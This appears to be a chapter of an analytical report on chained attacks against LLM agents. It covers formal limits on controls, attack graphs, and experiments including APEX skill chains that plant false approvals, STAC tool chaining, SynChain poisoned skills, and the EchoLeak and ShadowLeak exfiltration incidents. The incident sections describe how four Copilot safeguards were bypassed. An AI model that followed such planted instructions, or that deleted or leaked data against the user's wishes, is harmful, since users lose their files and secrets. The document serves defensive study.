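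One informed control makes a much bigger difference. If the company replaced one of its three uninformed controls with one that detected 90 percent of attacks, the share of attacks that passed would fall from 86 to 9 percent. In the DNS example, the new control could be one that tracked which file the value came from.

The 0.1 percent figure is optimistic even for attacks that aren't split into parts, because real controls rarely fail independently. Three filters built from the same collection of known prompts may all miss the same new wording. If they always missed the same attacks, their combined miss rate would be 10 percent, the same as a single filter's.

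### What a rule can decide from a local view

Steps in real attacks often contain some clue, so controls usually do a little better than chance. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived a limit that covers these intermediate cases in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*. Skills are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work, often from public collections that anyone can contribute to.

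In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize some files and keep the originals. A malicious skill has the agent write a record saying the summary is complete and a source file may now be deleted. A later skill tells the agent to act on the record. The record looks trustworthy because the summary really is complete, but it could read the same whether or not the user had permitted the deletion.

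The limit applies to any rule that decides from a local view, meaning only the information available at that step. Here, that is the record and its immediate context. The rule may be strict, or it may allow some views only part of the time. It can make two kinds of error:

- A false allow occurs when the user prohibited the action and the rule allows it. FA is the probability of this among prohibited requests.
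- A false denial occurs when the user permitted the action and the rule blocks it. FD is the probability of this among permitted requests.

P₊ describes how often each possible view occurs when the user has permitted the action, and P₋ does the same for prohibited actions. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of views. It is 0 if the views are distributed identically in both situations and 1 if they never overlap. The limit is:

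FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

The proof compares the share of permitted requests that the rule allows, 1 − FD, with the share of prohibited requests that it allows, FA. Because the rule's decision depends only on the view, the difference between these shares cannot exceed the distance between the two distributions. Therefore 1 − FD − FA ≤ TV(P₊, P₋), which rearranges to the limit.

For example, suppose a certain line appears in 30 percent of records when the user has permitted deletion and in 10 percent when the user has prohibited it, and the records are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 80 percent. A rule that allows deletion only when the line is present has 10 percent false allows and 70 percent false denials, because 70 percent of permitted records lack the line. Its error rates therefore add up to exactly the minimum.

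Results can be worse than the limit. If the line appeared in 60 percent of permitted records and 40 percent of prohibited ones, the distance would still be 0.2, but a rule that wrongly allowed at most 10 percent of prohibited requests would have to deny at least 85 percent of permitted ones.

The distance is zero for the uninformed controls in the layer arithmetic. Each lets through 95 percent of attack steps and blocks 5 percent of legitimate ones, so its error rates add up to 100 percent. Changing the threshold would lower one error rate only by raising the other.

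The limit doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. A rule that denies every deletion never allows an unauthorized one, but it also blocks every deletion the user wanted. Copying the record or checking that nobody has changed it doesn't help, because neither adds information about the user's permission. Consulting the original request helps, because the limit applies only to rules that rely on the local view alone.

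Dong and colleagues did not estimate the distance for real records, so their proof doesn't show how severe the problem is in practice. It also can't fully explain why agents in their experiments took the attacker's action in about three quarters of attempts, because those agents had received the user's request and could have consulted it. The limit better fits a separate filter that receives only the record or the proposed tool call.

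### Chu's theorem

Chu makes a related argument about the seven layers of an agent, which include its memory and its tools. Chu's theorem holds that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. It relies on two definitions:

- A control is pure if its alerts depend only on data from its own layer.
- An attack is localized if its payload appears in only one layer and leaves the data in every other layer statistically unchanged.

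A pure control on tools would therefore receive the same data with or without a localized attack on memory, and it would raise alerts at the same rate. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the distance between the data it receives with and without the attack is zero.

Nearly all of this follows from the definitions. If an attack changes nothing that a control examines, the control cannot react to it. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether real controls are pure and real attacks are localized.

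Chu argues that most deployed controls are pure. For instance, a filter that looks for improbable sequences of words cannot examine the numerical vectors in an agent's memory. The claim is plausible for many products, but Chu supports it with examples rather than a count of deployed controls.

Few harmful attacks are strictly localized. In Chu's refund example, a false rule stored in memory leads the agent, six weeks later, to pay out $2,000 without verification. The payment is a tool call, so the attack changes the data at the tool layer. A check there could stop the payment without reading the memory, by requiring proof of verification for every refund above $500.

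Chu's main text gives a looser version of the argument, in which the attack only has to introduce its payload in one layer. Chu infers that the data in other layers will stay the same, but that doesn't follow, because the model reads its memory and acts on it. The formal version in the appendix avoids this problem by defining a localized attack to require that the data in other layers stay unchanged. It also excludes controls that read several layers, attacks whose payload spans layers, and effects that the agent carries from one layer to another.

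Many of the attacks that matter most fall under these exclusions. Chu writes that dangerous attacks often span several layers. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) reports that real failures cross boundaries but that many benchmarks test one boundary at a time.

A control that cannot detect an attack may still prevent its harm. If a company requires human approval for every refund above $500, the rule applies to both honest and fraudulent refunds of that size, but the reviewer can reject the fraudulent ones.

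The theorem is most useful as a reminder to check what data each control receives. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives two examples from privacy. Measures that keep a model from memorizing personal data don't stop a search index from returning documents to the wrong user. Access rules for the index don't protect a secret that a developer has written into the system prompt.

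A single attack category can include attacks that need different controls. Chu compared five documented attacks with OWASP's list and found that the ones under Prompt Injection belonged to three layers: the underlying model, memory, and coordination between agents. Each layer needed its own controls, so a company with one filter for the whole category could leave two layers without controls.

### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

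*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that approving each agent or tool separately before connecting them doesn't guarantee a safe system either. The proof needs only three capabilities. In the DNS example, these are reading the credential, writing a public record, and publishing the credential, which requires the other two. An agent that can only read the credential can't leak it, and neither can an agent that can only write public records, but the two working together can.

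Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The theorem doesn't show that any particular combination is unsafe. A reviewer could prevent this leak by removing either of the agents' permissions.

Companies can't simply forbid combinations of capabilities, because ordinary work depends on them. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent included a step that needed several capabilities at once.

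A control that examines the combination can be more selective. Suppose that, out of 1,000 ordinary tasks, 200 read a credential to log in to a service, another 200 write public DNS records, and none do both. To be sure of stopping the leak, a control that examines only file reads would have to block the first 200 tasks, and one that examines only DNS updates would have to block the other 200. A control that examines both could stop the leak without blocking any of the 1,000.

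Even a control that receives everything has limits, because no algorithm can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking some that don't. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* using Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide nontrivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute.

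A list of approved tools doesn't avoid this problem if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. The permission check passes because the interpreter is approved, even though the program in its input is dangerous. Limits on time and memory can make the question decidable, but Franco and Gershenson show that answering it in general remains impractical.

These results cover all possible programs, which is far more than most companies need. A company can remove the interpreter from an agent that only answers support tickets, or accept a control that blocks some harmless programs. But it can't expect a perfect filter for an agent that may run any code.

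Researchers worked on the problem of combining secure parts long before language models existed. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, traces it to work by Daryl McCullough in 1987. A central example is noninterference. Roughly, a system has this property if the actions of users with access to secrets don't change what other users can observe. Such a property may not survive when someone connects two systems that each have it, a problem examined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988).

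Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that combining two systems preserves noninterference if there is no feedback between them, meaning that nothing one system sends out can return to it through the other. They also found a way to preserve the property when there is feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, that a combined system always has if each of its parts has it.

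Secure parts can therefore make a secure whole if designers choose the right property and connect the parts in the right way. This is harder with agents because they depend on feedback, with each tool result influencing the next call. The older theorems also apply to systems with exact specifications. Nobody has such a specification for a filter that recognizes most known jailbreaks, so little can be proved about how it behaves in combination with other controls.

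Software engineers call a similar problem feature interaction, in which features that work separately cause trouble together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to the software that surrounds an agent's model. One established remedy is to test settings in combination as well as individually.

### Attack graphs

Network security has long used attack graphs to represent combinations of attack steps. Each point in the graph is a state of the network, such as "the intruder can log in to the mail server", and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A chained attack is a path through the graph to the intruder's goal.

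Red teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred points. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), Sheyner and colleagues generated them automatically with model checking, in which a program systematically explores the states that a described system can reach. They tested the method on a small network with a firewall and an intrusion detection system.

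An attack graph also gives a different way to choose controls. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing look for the smallest set of measures that leaves the attacker no path to the goal. Suppose an agent could leak a credential through a DNS record, an email or a web request. A company that treated these as separate attacks might install three filters. The graph would show that all three paths begin when the agent reads the credential, so removing its access to the credential would block them all.

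This choice is easy with three paths, but no known method finds the smallest set quickly for every large graph. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* offers an approximate method with a proven limit on how far its result can be from the best one. The paper also estimates an intruder's chance of success, so a company can compare a measure's benefit with its cost.

Attack graphs can also miss attacks, because they include only actions that someone has described. If an analyst described the DNS tool only as a way to update addresses, the graph would have no path from the credential to the public record. An agent can leak a secret through almost any tool that accepts text. The analyst therefore has to describe everything each tool can do with the data it receives, including uses its designers never intended.

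## Experiments and incidents with chained attacks

Theorems and attack graphs can show that a chain of permitted steps may get past controls, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains by building one. To measure that, researchers need to pursue the same harmful goal on the same system with and without the chain.

### One goal, four versions of the attack

Dong and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026, in the paper that also describes the limit on rules with a local view. Their attack, APEX, takes a user's ordinary task and an action the attacker wants, and generates a set of malicious skills, usually four or five. Each set follows the pattern of the earlier deletion example, in which one skill plants a false approval in the agent's progress record and a later skill gets the agent to act on it.

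The team tested four actions: sending the user's files to an outside address, downloading and running a script, deleting a file, and writing false content into the finished work. An attempt counted as a success only if the action took place, so marking a file for deletion was not enough.

On two models, they kept the goal fixed and changed how the skills presented it. Each percentage in the table comes from 115 attempts.

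| Version | What the agent received | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | Several skills and a record that claims approval | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Approval denied | The same chain, but the record says the action is unauthorized | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Merged workflow | The task and attack instructions in a single skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| Direct instruction | A single skill that states the attacker's goal | 3.5% | 3.5% |

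On GPT-5.4, the full chain succeeded 97 times and the merged workflow 20 times, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The cause is less clear, because merging the skills also replaced the written record with information the agent kept in its working memory, and either change could have mattered.

The gap also varies by action. Deletions made up 14 of the merged workflow's 20 successes. It succeeded in 56 percent of deletion attempts, compared with 84 percent for the full chain. The merged workflow never got GPT-5.4 to write false content, which the full chain did in 90.3 percent of attempts.

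The false approval seems to account for much of the attack's success. When the record denied approval and the rest of the chain stayed the same, success on GPT-5.4 fell by 57 percentage points. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the false approval, because the altered record contained an explicit prohibition and a neutral record would not. Even so, the agent carried out the action in 27 percent of attempts after its own notes had marked it as unauthorized.

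The APEX chain contains a lie about permission, so not all of its steps are innocent. Chaining presumably helps the attack by placing that lie in a document that the agent wrote itself.

The length of a chain is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because adding more skills did not reliably make attacks more successful. With GPT-5.4, the success rate of the attack that wrote false content fell from 90.3 to 45.2 percent when the team added a fifth skill that served only as a placeholder.

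Across six models, the full chain succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2 percent. The rate ranged from 59 percent on Grok 4.5 to 84 percent on GPT-5.4, and it exceeded 50 percent for every combination of model and action.

Users would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because the share of automatic checks that the agent's normal work passed on GPT-5.4 changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average. In a fifth attack, the record contained an instruction to start another round of work each time the agent finished one. Kimi K2.6 then processed 36 times as much text on average, but its work still passed 77 percent of the checks. A customer who tested only the result would not have noticed the extra processing until the bill arrived.

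These rates are for a well-prepared attacker who knew the topic of the user's request and the agent's starting files, and who could rehearse each chain on a copy of the task. After a failed rehearsal, the attacker saw a report of whether the agent had failed to write the record or had declined to act on it, then revised the skills. Someone who publishes a skill for strangers would know less about their files. This kind of rehearsal also especially suits chains, so an attacker who refined a single skill just as carefully might do better than 17.4 percent.

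### Asking the agent to check its own records

Dong and colleagues also tested a defense on GPT-5.4. After each skill ran, the agent received a list of the files that had changed and an instruction to treat them as untrusted. It was supposed to check the files' contents against the user's request before acting on them.

The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 84.3 to 59.1 percent. It worked best against false content, where the rate fell from 90.3 to 41.9 percent, and much less well against deletion, where the rate fell from 84 to 76 percent. The attacker did not revise the chains in response, so the defense might be less effective against an attacker who did.

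The defense also did a lot of damage to ordinary work. In 72 tasks without malicious skills, the share of checks passed fell from 86.7 to 56.3 percent. An agent needs its earlier notes to work through a long task, but this agent had instructions to distrust all of them. The model also still made the final decision, since nothing outside it could block a deletion that the user had prohibited.

### STAC and the user as attacker

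Earlier evidence comes from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), first released in September 2025. In STAC, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, the attacker is the person giving the agent instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to clear out all ZIP files. Each request is normal housekeeping, but together they leave no copy of the document.

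The team built 483 such cases, each with two to six tool calls, where only the last was meant to be harmful. GPT-4.1 planned the calls, and a program built on the same model ran them in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. A second model wrote plausible requests that would lead to the early calls.

The tested agents received a prepared conversation in which those early steps had already happened, so they never carried them out themselves. The attacker then had up to three turns to get the agent to take the final action. Li and colleagues argue that someone who has taken over an account could forge such a history. But an attacker who can't forge one would have to persuade the agent to carry out every step, and the agent might refuse at any of them.

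On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0 percent of cases after one turn and 91.2 percent after three. The eight models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, are now old. The team also used GPT-4.1 to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and ran each test only once.

To measure what the history added, Li and colleagues removed it and pursued the same final goal with a single prompt. This succeeded in 72.8 percent of 390 cases, compared with 95.1 percent for the full attack, so most of the success didn't require a chain. Some of the 22-point difference may come from extra tries, because the single prompt had one try and the full attack had up to three.

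Success was much lower with real file and browser tools, where the attacker could read the tools' descriptions but did not know what data the tools held. On a matched set of 32 tasks, GPT-4.1 carried out the harmful action in 35.5 percent of cases when the attacker had prepared a chain and 12.5 percent when the attacker improvised. The relative gain is large, but the difference is only about seven tasks.

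Li and colleagues tried several defenses on GPT-4.1, all added to its instructions. One of these, spotlighting, marks text so that a model can distinguish a user's words from the developer's instructions. With spotlighting, the attack still succeeded in 92.5 percent of cases after three turns, compared with 93.4 percent without a defense. Telling the two sources apart doesn't help much when the user's requests look legitimate.

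Another defense prompted the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. It cut the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4 to 58.6 percent, but the rate was back up to 86.7 percent by the third turn. The third-turn rate was lower, at 78.1 percent, with ToolShield, which gives the agent guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments.

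Surprisingly, an attacker that knew the exact wording of a defense did 7 to 10 percentage points worse than the original attacker, which simply continued the conversation. The informed attacker argued against the defense, for instance by calling the request hypothetical, and this gave the agent a reason to be suspicious. This is some evidence that the prepared history mattered more than clever wording, at least against these defenses.

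### Chaining compared with persuasion

The models in STAC predate much of the recent safety training. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, some newer than STAC's, on 644 cases covering five kinds of long attack. In tool chaining, adapted from STAC, the attacker obtains the harmful result through a series of harmless-looking tool calls. In intent hijacking, the attacker tries over several turns to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task.

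Tool chaining succeeded in 73.3 to 96.3 percent of cases, depending on the model, and succeeded more often than hijacking on all six models. The difference was largest for Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. Hijacking succeeded against Claude in 27.2 percent of cases, and chaining in 73.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Claude's safeguards resist open persuasion but miss a goal that an attacker has split into individual tool calls.

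That is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. The attacker had up to 20 turns for chaining and only seven for hijacking, and in the team's own experiments, success rose with the number of turns.

They made a closer comparison for a different attack, in which malicious text in web pages or emails gives the agent an extra task. The effect of spreading the text over several steps depended heavily on the model. The success rate rose from 50.7 to 86.8 percent on Llama 3 and from 2.1 to 21.5 percent on GPT-5.1, but by only two percentage points on Gemini 3. Claude 4.5 resisted both versions every time.

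The team also tested two defenses against both hijacking and chaining: a safety reminder added to the agent's instructions, and Llama Guard, a classifier for malicious prompts. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models.

| Attack | No defense | Safety reminder | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that defenses designed for single-prompt attacks don't reliably stop longer ones, but their figures show that Llama Guard stopped about two fifths of the chaining attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It did almost nothing against hijacking. Many of the chained prompts must therefore have contained something the filter could detect, even though the method aims for steps that look harmless. Whether a company could use the filter also depends on how many ordinary requests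 it would block, which success rates don't measure.

### Chains that fade

A chain can also extend over several tasks. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built AGATE) studied agents that write and reuse their own skills. The attacker supplies the company with a model trained to hide harmful instructions in the skills it writes. From then on, the attacker sends nothing, and every task the agent receives is harmless.

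The researchers varied the number of tasks the hidden instructions had to persist through before causing harm. The table shows the average attack success rate across three agent programs (OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code) running without defenses.

| Tasks in the chain | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 35.6% |
| 4 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% |

The team attributes the decline to the way agents manage their memory. An agent that summarizes or drops old notes to save space may lose the hidden instructions too. The completion rate for ordinary work also fell as chains grew longer, but more slowly, from 87 percent with two tasks to 59 percent with five. An attack counted as successful only if the harm occurred in the last task and not before, so an attacker who didn't care about the timing might succeed more often.

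The number of times information passes from one task to the next may matter more than the time between tasks. In Chu's refund example, the agent stores a false rule once and retrieves it once, six weeks later. That attack resembles a chain of two tasks, so the poor results of attacks across four or five tasks give little reason to think it would fail.

SynChain also shows that one control can affect similar attacks very differently. GuardAgent, a defense that audits an agent's behavior, cut the success rate of an older external-skill attack from 100 to 20 percent in single-task tests on OpenClaw. It cut SynChain's success rate only from 98.9 to 87.8 percent. Both attacks work through a poisoned skill, so a company could easily put them in the same row of its table.

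### How much the chain adds

Depending on the study, a "chain" links several skills, tool calls or tasks. Among the studies that include an attack with less or no chaining, the gain from chaining varies widely.

| Test | With the chain | Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX on GPT-5.4 | 84.3% | 17.4% with one merged skill | Where the agent kept its notes |
| STAC in simulation | 95.1% | 72.8% with one prompt | The number of tries |
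| STAC with real tools | 35.5% | 12.5% with an improvised attack | The improvised attack could also take several turns |
| AgentLAB on Claude 4.5 | 73.3% | 27.2% with persuasion | The method and the number of turns |

Part of the variation arises because success rates can't exceed 100 percent. A chain can add at most 27 points to an attack that already succeeds 73 percent of the time, but far more to one that agents nearly always refuse. Chaining should therefore matter most for the actions that a model's safety training covers best. The APEX results fit this, since the direct instruction almost always failed. However, none of the comparisons changes only the chaining.

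All four studies also rely on scenarios that researchers built to make an attack possible. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept only chains they had executed in the environment. The success rates therefore apply only when an attacker already has a workable chain and the necessary access. They don't measure how often attackers find such chains in real products, where an agent may lack one of the tools or a person may have to approve the last step.

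### Requests divided between sessions

An attacker can also divide a harmful request into parts that look harmless and give them to separate sessions, accounts or models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that this can work even if no single model would complete the harmful task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a real operation against thirty targets in which attackers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's experiments, a monitor that read one transcript at a time caught attacks spread over several accounts only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. A monitor that grouped related transcripts from different accounts caught them about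 30 percent earlier. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that if attackers can retry from accounts the service cannot link, no monitor that relies on the requests alone can reliably stop them without also blocking many legitimate users.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Public accounts of chained attacks on deployed products are rare. One of the best documented is EchoLeak, which researchers at the security company Aim demonstrated in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how an outsider could obtain some of that data by sending a single email.

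The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions and, as in the support ticket example, leaked sensitive information through the address of an image that the employee's browser loaded automatically. The attack had to get past four safeguards to do this.

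| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it did not prevent the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Stop malicious instructions before they reach the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | Delete outside links and images from Copilot's answers | It did not recognize a less common way of writing them |
| Browser content policy | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service could fetch content from other sites |
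| Source references | Show which documents an answer draws on | The email asked the reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied |

The safeguards made the attack harder. The browser policy blocked images from the researchers' server, and their first workaround succeeded only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. They had to use the Teams service to avoid that step.

EchoLeak also differs from the DNS example, in which every control could work as designed, because the classifier and the link removal both missed something they were meant to catch. A better version of either might have stopped this email. The browser policy allowed the image request, as its rules required, because the request went to an approved Microsoft address, but those rules did not cover what the Teams service would do next.

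The combined safeguards failed because each examined a different feature, such as the email's wording or the image's address, and none checked whether a message from outside the company should determine what Copilot did with internal documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and considers it the core of the attack.

The incident is also hard to classify. Ravia finds that it could fit three OWASP categories and considers indirect prompt injection the best match. Reddy and Gujral (2025) assign its steps to five categories in *EchoLeak*. Ravia proposes finer categories. For example, programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows after distinguishing them from other buffer overflows, a broader family of memory errors. The example is a good argument for naming new kinds of attack, although Aim also sells protection against the kind it named.

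Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a chain could work in a widely used product, but not that criminals were using one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

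Reddy and Gujral describe two changes Microsoft made. Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. The first change closes one route for the data, while the second limits an outsider's influence whatever route the data would take. The second also makes Copilot less useful to someone who wants a summary of customers' emails.

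The difference matters because a similar attack can send data out by another route. Researchers demonstrated this with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with their data in it. OpenAI's service made the request itself, so a policy in the employee's browser could not have blocked it, and the employer's monitoring might have had no record of it.

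## Describing a system by what it can do

Keeping outside messages out of Copilot's context would have stopped EchoLeak even if no one had recognized the attack. A capability-based defense also works without identifying the attack. It starts from what the system can do and limits its actions, how they can be combined, or the data they may carry.

### Listing what is allowed

Security engineers argued for describing a system by what it can do long before LLMs existed. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) criticized the habit of blocking known dangers and allowing everything else. He described early network managers who switched off three risky services and left the rest open. A typical antivirus program of the time recognized about 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's computer had about 30 legitimate programs. The shorter list is far easier to maintain, and a computer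 that runs only those programs also blocks viruses nobody has seen before.

Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated to list everything they relied on. He had little patience with this objection, but it is stronger for agents. An agent's mail tool accepts any text and any address, so approving the tool approves a huge number of actions. In the DNS example, where an agent published a credential in a public record, the agent used only permitted tools. A company therefore has to list something more specific than tools, such as who may receive a message or what data it may contain.

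OWASP advises assuming that every model will eventually be fooled, which also leads to limits of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP considers the most effective approach to prompt injection to be restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. The main control in the Prompt Injection category therefore doesn't depend on detecting an injection. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits while an agent is running.

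Writers on agent security use the word "capability" in three senses:

- In risk analysis, a capability is a kind of action, such as running code or making payments. A company lists what each agent can do and looks up the risks.
- In rules on combinations, it is a broad property of an agent, such as access to private data. A company prevents certain properties from occurring together.
- In operating systems, and in defenses that borrow from them, it is authority or a record of permissions attached to a particular object or piece of data. Software checks it when a program or agent acts.

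### Risk analysis by capability

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduced the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework for central teams that oversee many agents in one organization. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyze capabilities rather than individual tools. Several search tools may let an agent do the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, may let it do many different things. Controls written for each tool would also soon go out of date.

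A team using the framework first describes the agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers the connections between agents, their access rights and the monitoring. Capabilities are the actions the agent can take on its own, which the framework divides into 13 kinds, including code execution, business transactions, and file and data management.

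The team then considers how each of these elements could fail. In an agent failure, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong goal. In external manipulation, an attacker tricks it. In a tool or resource malfunction, something the agent depends on breaks or is compromised. The team matches each failure with the hazards it could cause, such as a data breach or the spread of false information.

The team scores each risk on the resulting list from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood in its own organization, then adds controls only for those that reach its thresholds. The table follows one risk for a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes research reports.

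| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Internet and search access, a capability |
| Failure mode | External manipulation |
| Risk | Prompt injection through malicious websites |
| Hazards | All security and safety hazards in the framework |
| Impact | 4, because the harm could extend beyond the agent and damage the company's reputation |
| Likelihood | 5, because people have demonstrated the attack in real cases and it requires no access to the company's systems |
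| Thresholds | 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the risk needs controls |
| Controls | Detect injections in the input, filter web content before adding it to a prompt, and use a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages |

This row still pairs a familiar attack category with controls, but the team arrives at it by starting from what the agent can do. The controls therefore depend on the agent. An agent that can't read websites doesn't need this row, while one that can both read websites and run code gets additional rows for running code.

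The framework also accounts more clearly for harm that involves no attacker. Its entry on file deletion covers both an agent that makes a mistake and one that an attacker has manipulated. The draft list of controls includes keeping earlier versions of files, which helps in either case.

Known attacks still influence the list. The framework's four components, three aspects of design, 13 capabilities, three failure modes and nine hazards produce 540 combinations. Many make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the list manageable but, as with ATLAS, can exclude a threat that nobody has reported.

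The likelihood scores can have the same effect. In the research agent example, Khoo and colleagues gave a score of 3 to the risk that the agent would repeat personal information, partly because nobody had shown that the known attacks worked against agents that search the web. That was below the example's threshold of 4. A company that scores risks this way may wait for a successful attack before it adds a control.

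Risks from combinations of capabilities also get little attention. Khoo and colleagues mention them among residual risks, those that remain after a team has added controls. Yet 13 capabilities form only 78 pairs, far fewer than the techniques in ATLAS do, so a team could review them all, although each pair would cover many different attacks.

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically. Their worked examples also don't quite match their draft list of risks. They count 48 applicable risks for a coding agent, but the list has only 46.

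### Rules on combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, starts from the combinations. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of these properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
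- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An ordinary email assistant can have all three. It reads a private mailbox, anyone can send it a message, and it can send replies. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password reset emails and then delete them. The attacker could use the forwarded emails to take over the user's other accounts, and deleting the originals would make the theft harder to notice.

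An assistant without a mail tool could still leak data through a web address, as in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the route the data took, but someone who connects tools from different suppliers may have no vendor to close it. A single tool can also have all three properties, as when one GitHub connection let an agent read public comments, open private code and publish its changes.

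Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule, drawing on Willison's trifecta and a policy from the Chromium browser project. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: It can access sensitive systems or private data.
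- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta advises against letting the agent work on its own. Its actions then need approval from a person or another reliable form of validation.

The table applies the rule to the email assistant and shows how each change would affect the theft of password reset emails.

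| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | It processes messages only from trusted senders | The attacker's email never reaches the model |
| B | It runs in a test environment without the real mailbox | It has no real reset emails to forward |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft, and needs approval to delete anything | The reset emails stay in the mailbox |

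Each change has a drawback. The assistant can't summarize a new customer's message if it accepts mail only from trusted senders, and it can't manage real mail from a test environment. Limiting what it can send and delete keeps it more useful, but someone has to approve replies to new contacts. Meta recognizes that people may approve a warning without thinking.

The difference between Willison's third condition and Meta's property C matters if the assistant can delete messages but can't send data out. It avoids the lethal trifecta because it can't leak the reset emails, but an attacker could still tell it to delete every message from the user's bank. The Rule of Two covers this case because deletion changes state.

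Meta's example of a travel assistant shows how a company can limit property C without removing it. The assistant searches the web and has the traveler's private details. It asks the traveler to confirm every booking or payment, and it opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself. An attacker therefore can't get it to add a passport number to a web address and open the result. This would block the route ShadowLeak used, even if the agent had followed the malicious instructions up to that point.

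Meta also lets an agent change which two properties it has. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then give up external communication permanently and connect to the company's internal systems. Text from a malicious website could still influence the agent after the switch, but it couldn't make the agent send internal data to the attacker.

Meta's rule applies to a single session, which makes it harder to use with an agent that has a memory. In Chu's refund example, the second session may appear to have no untrustworthy input, because the false rule now comes from the agent's own notes. To apply Meta's rule correctly, a company would have to treat those notes as untrustworthy unless it knew where they came from.

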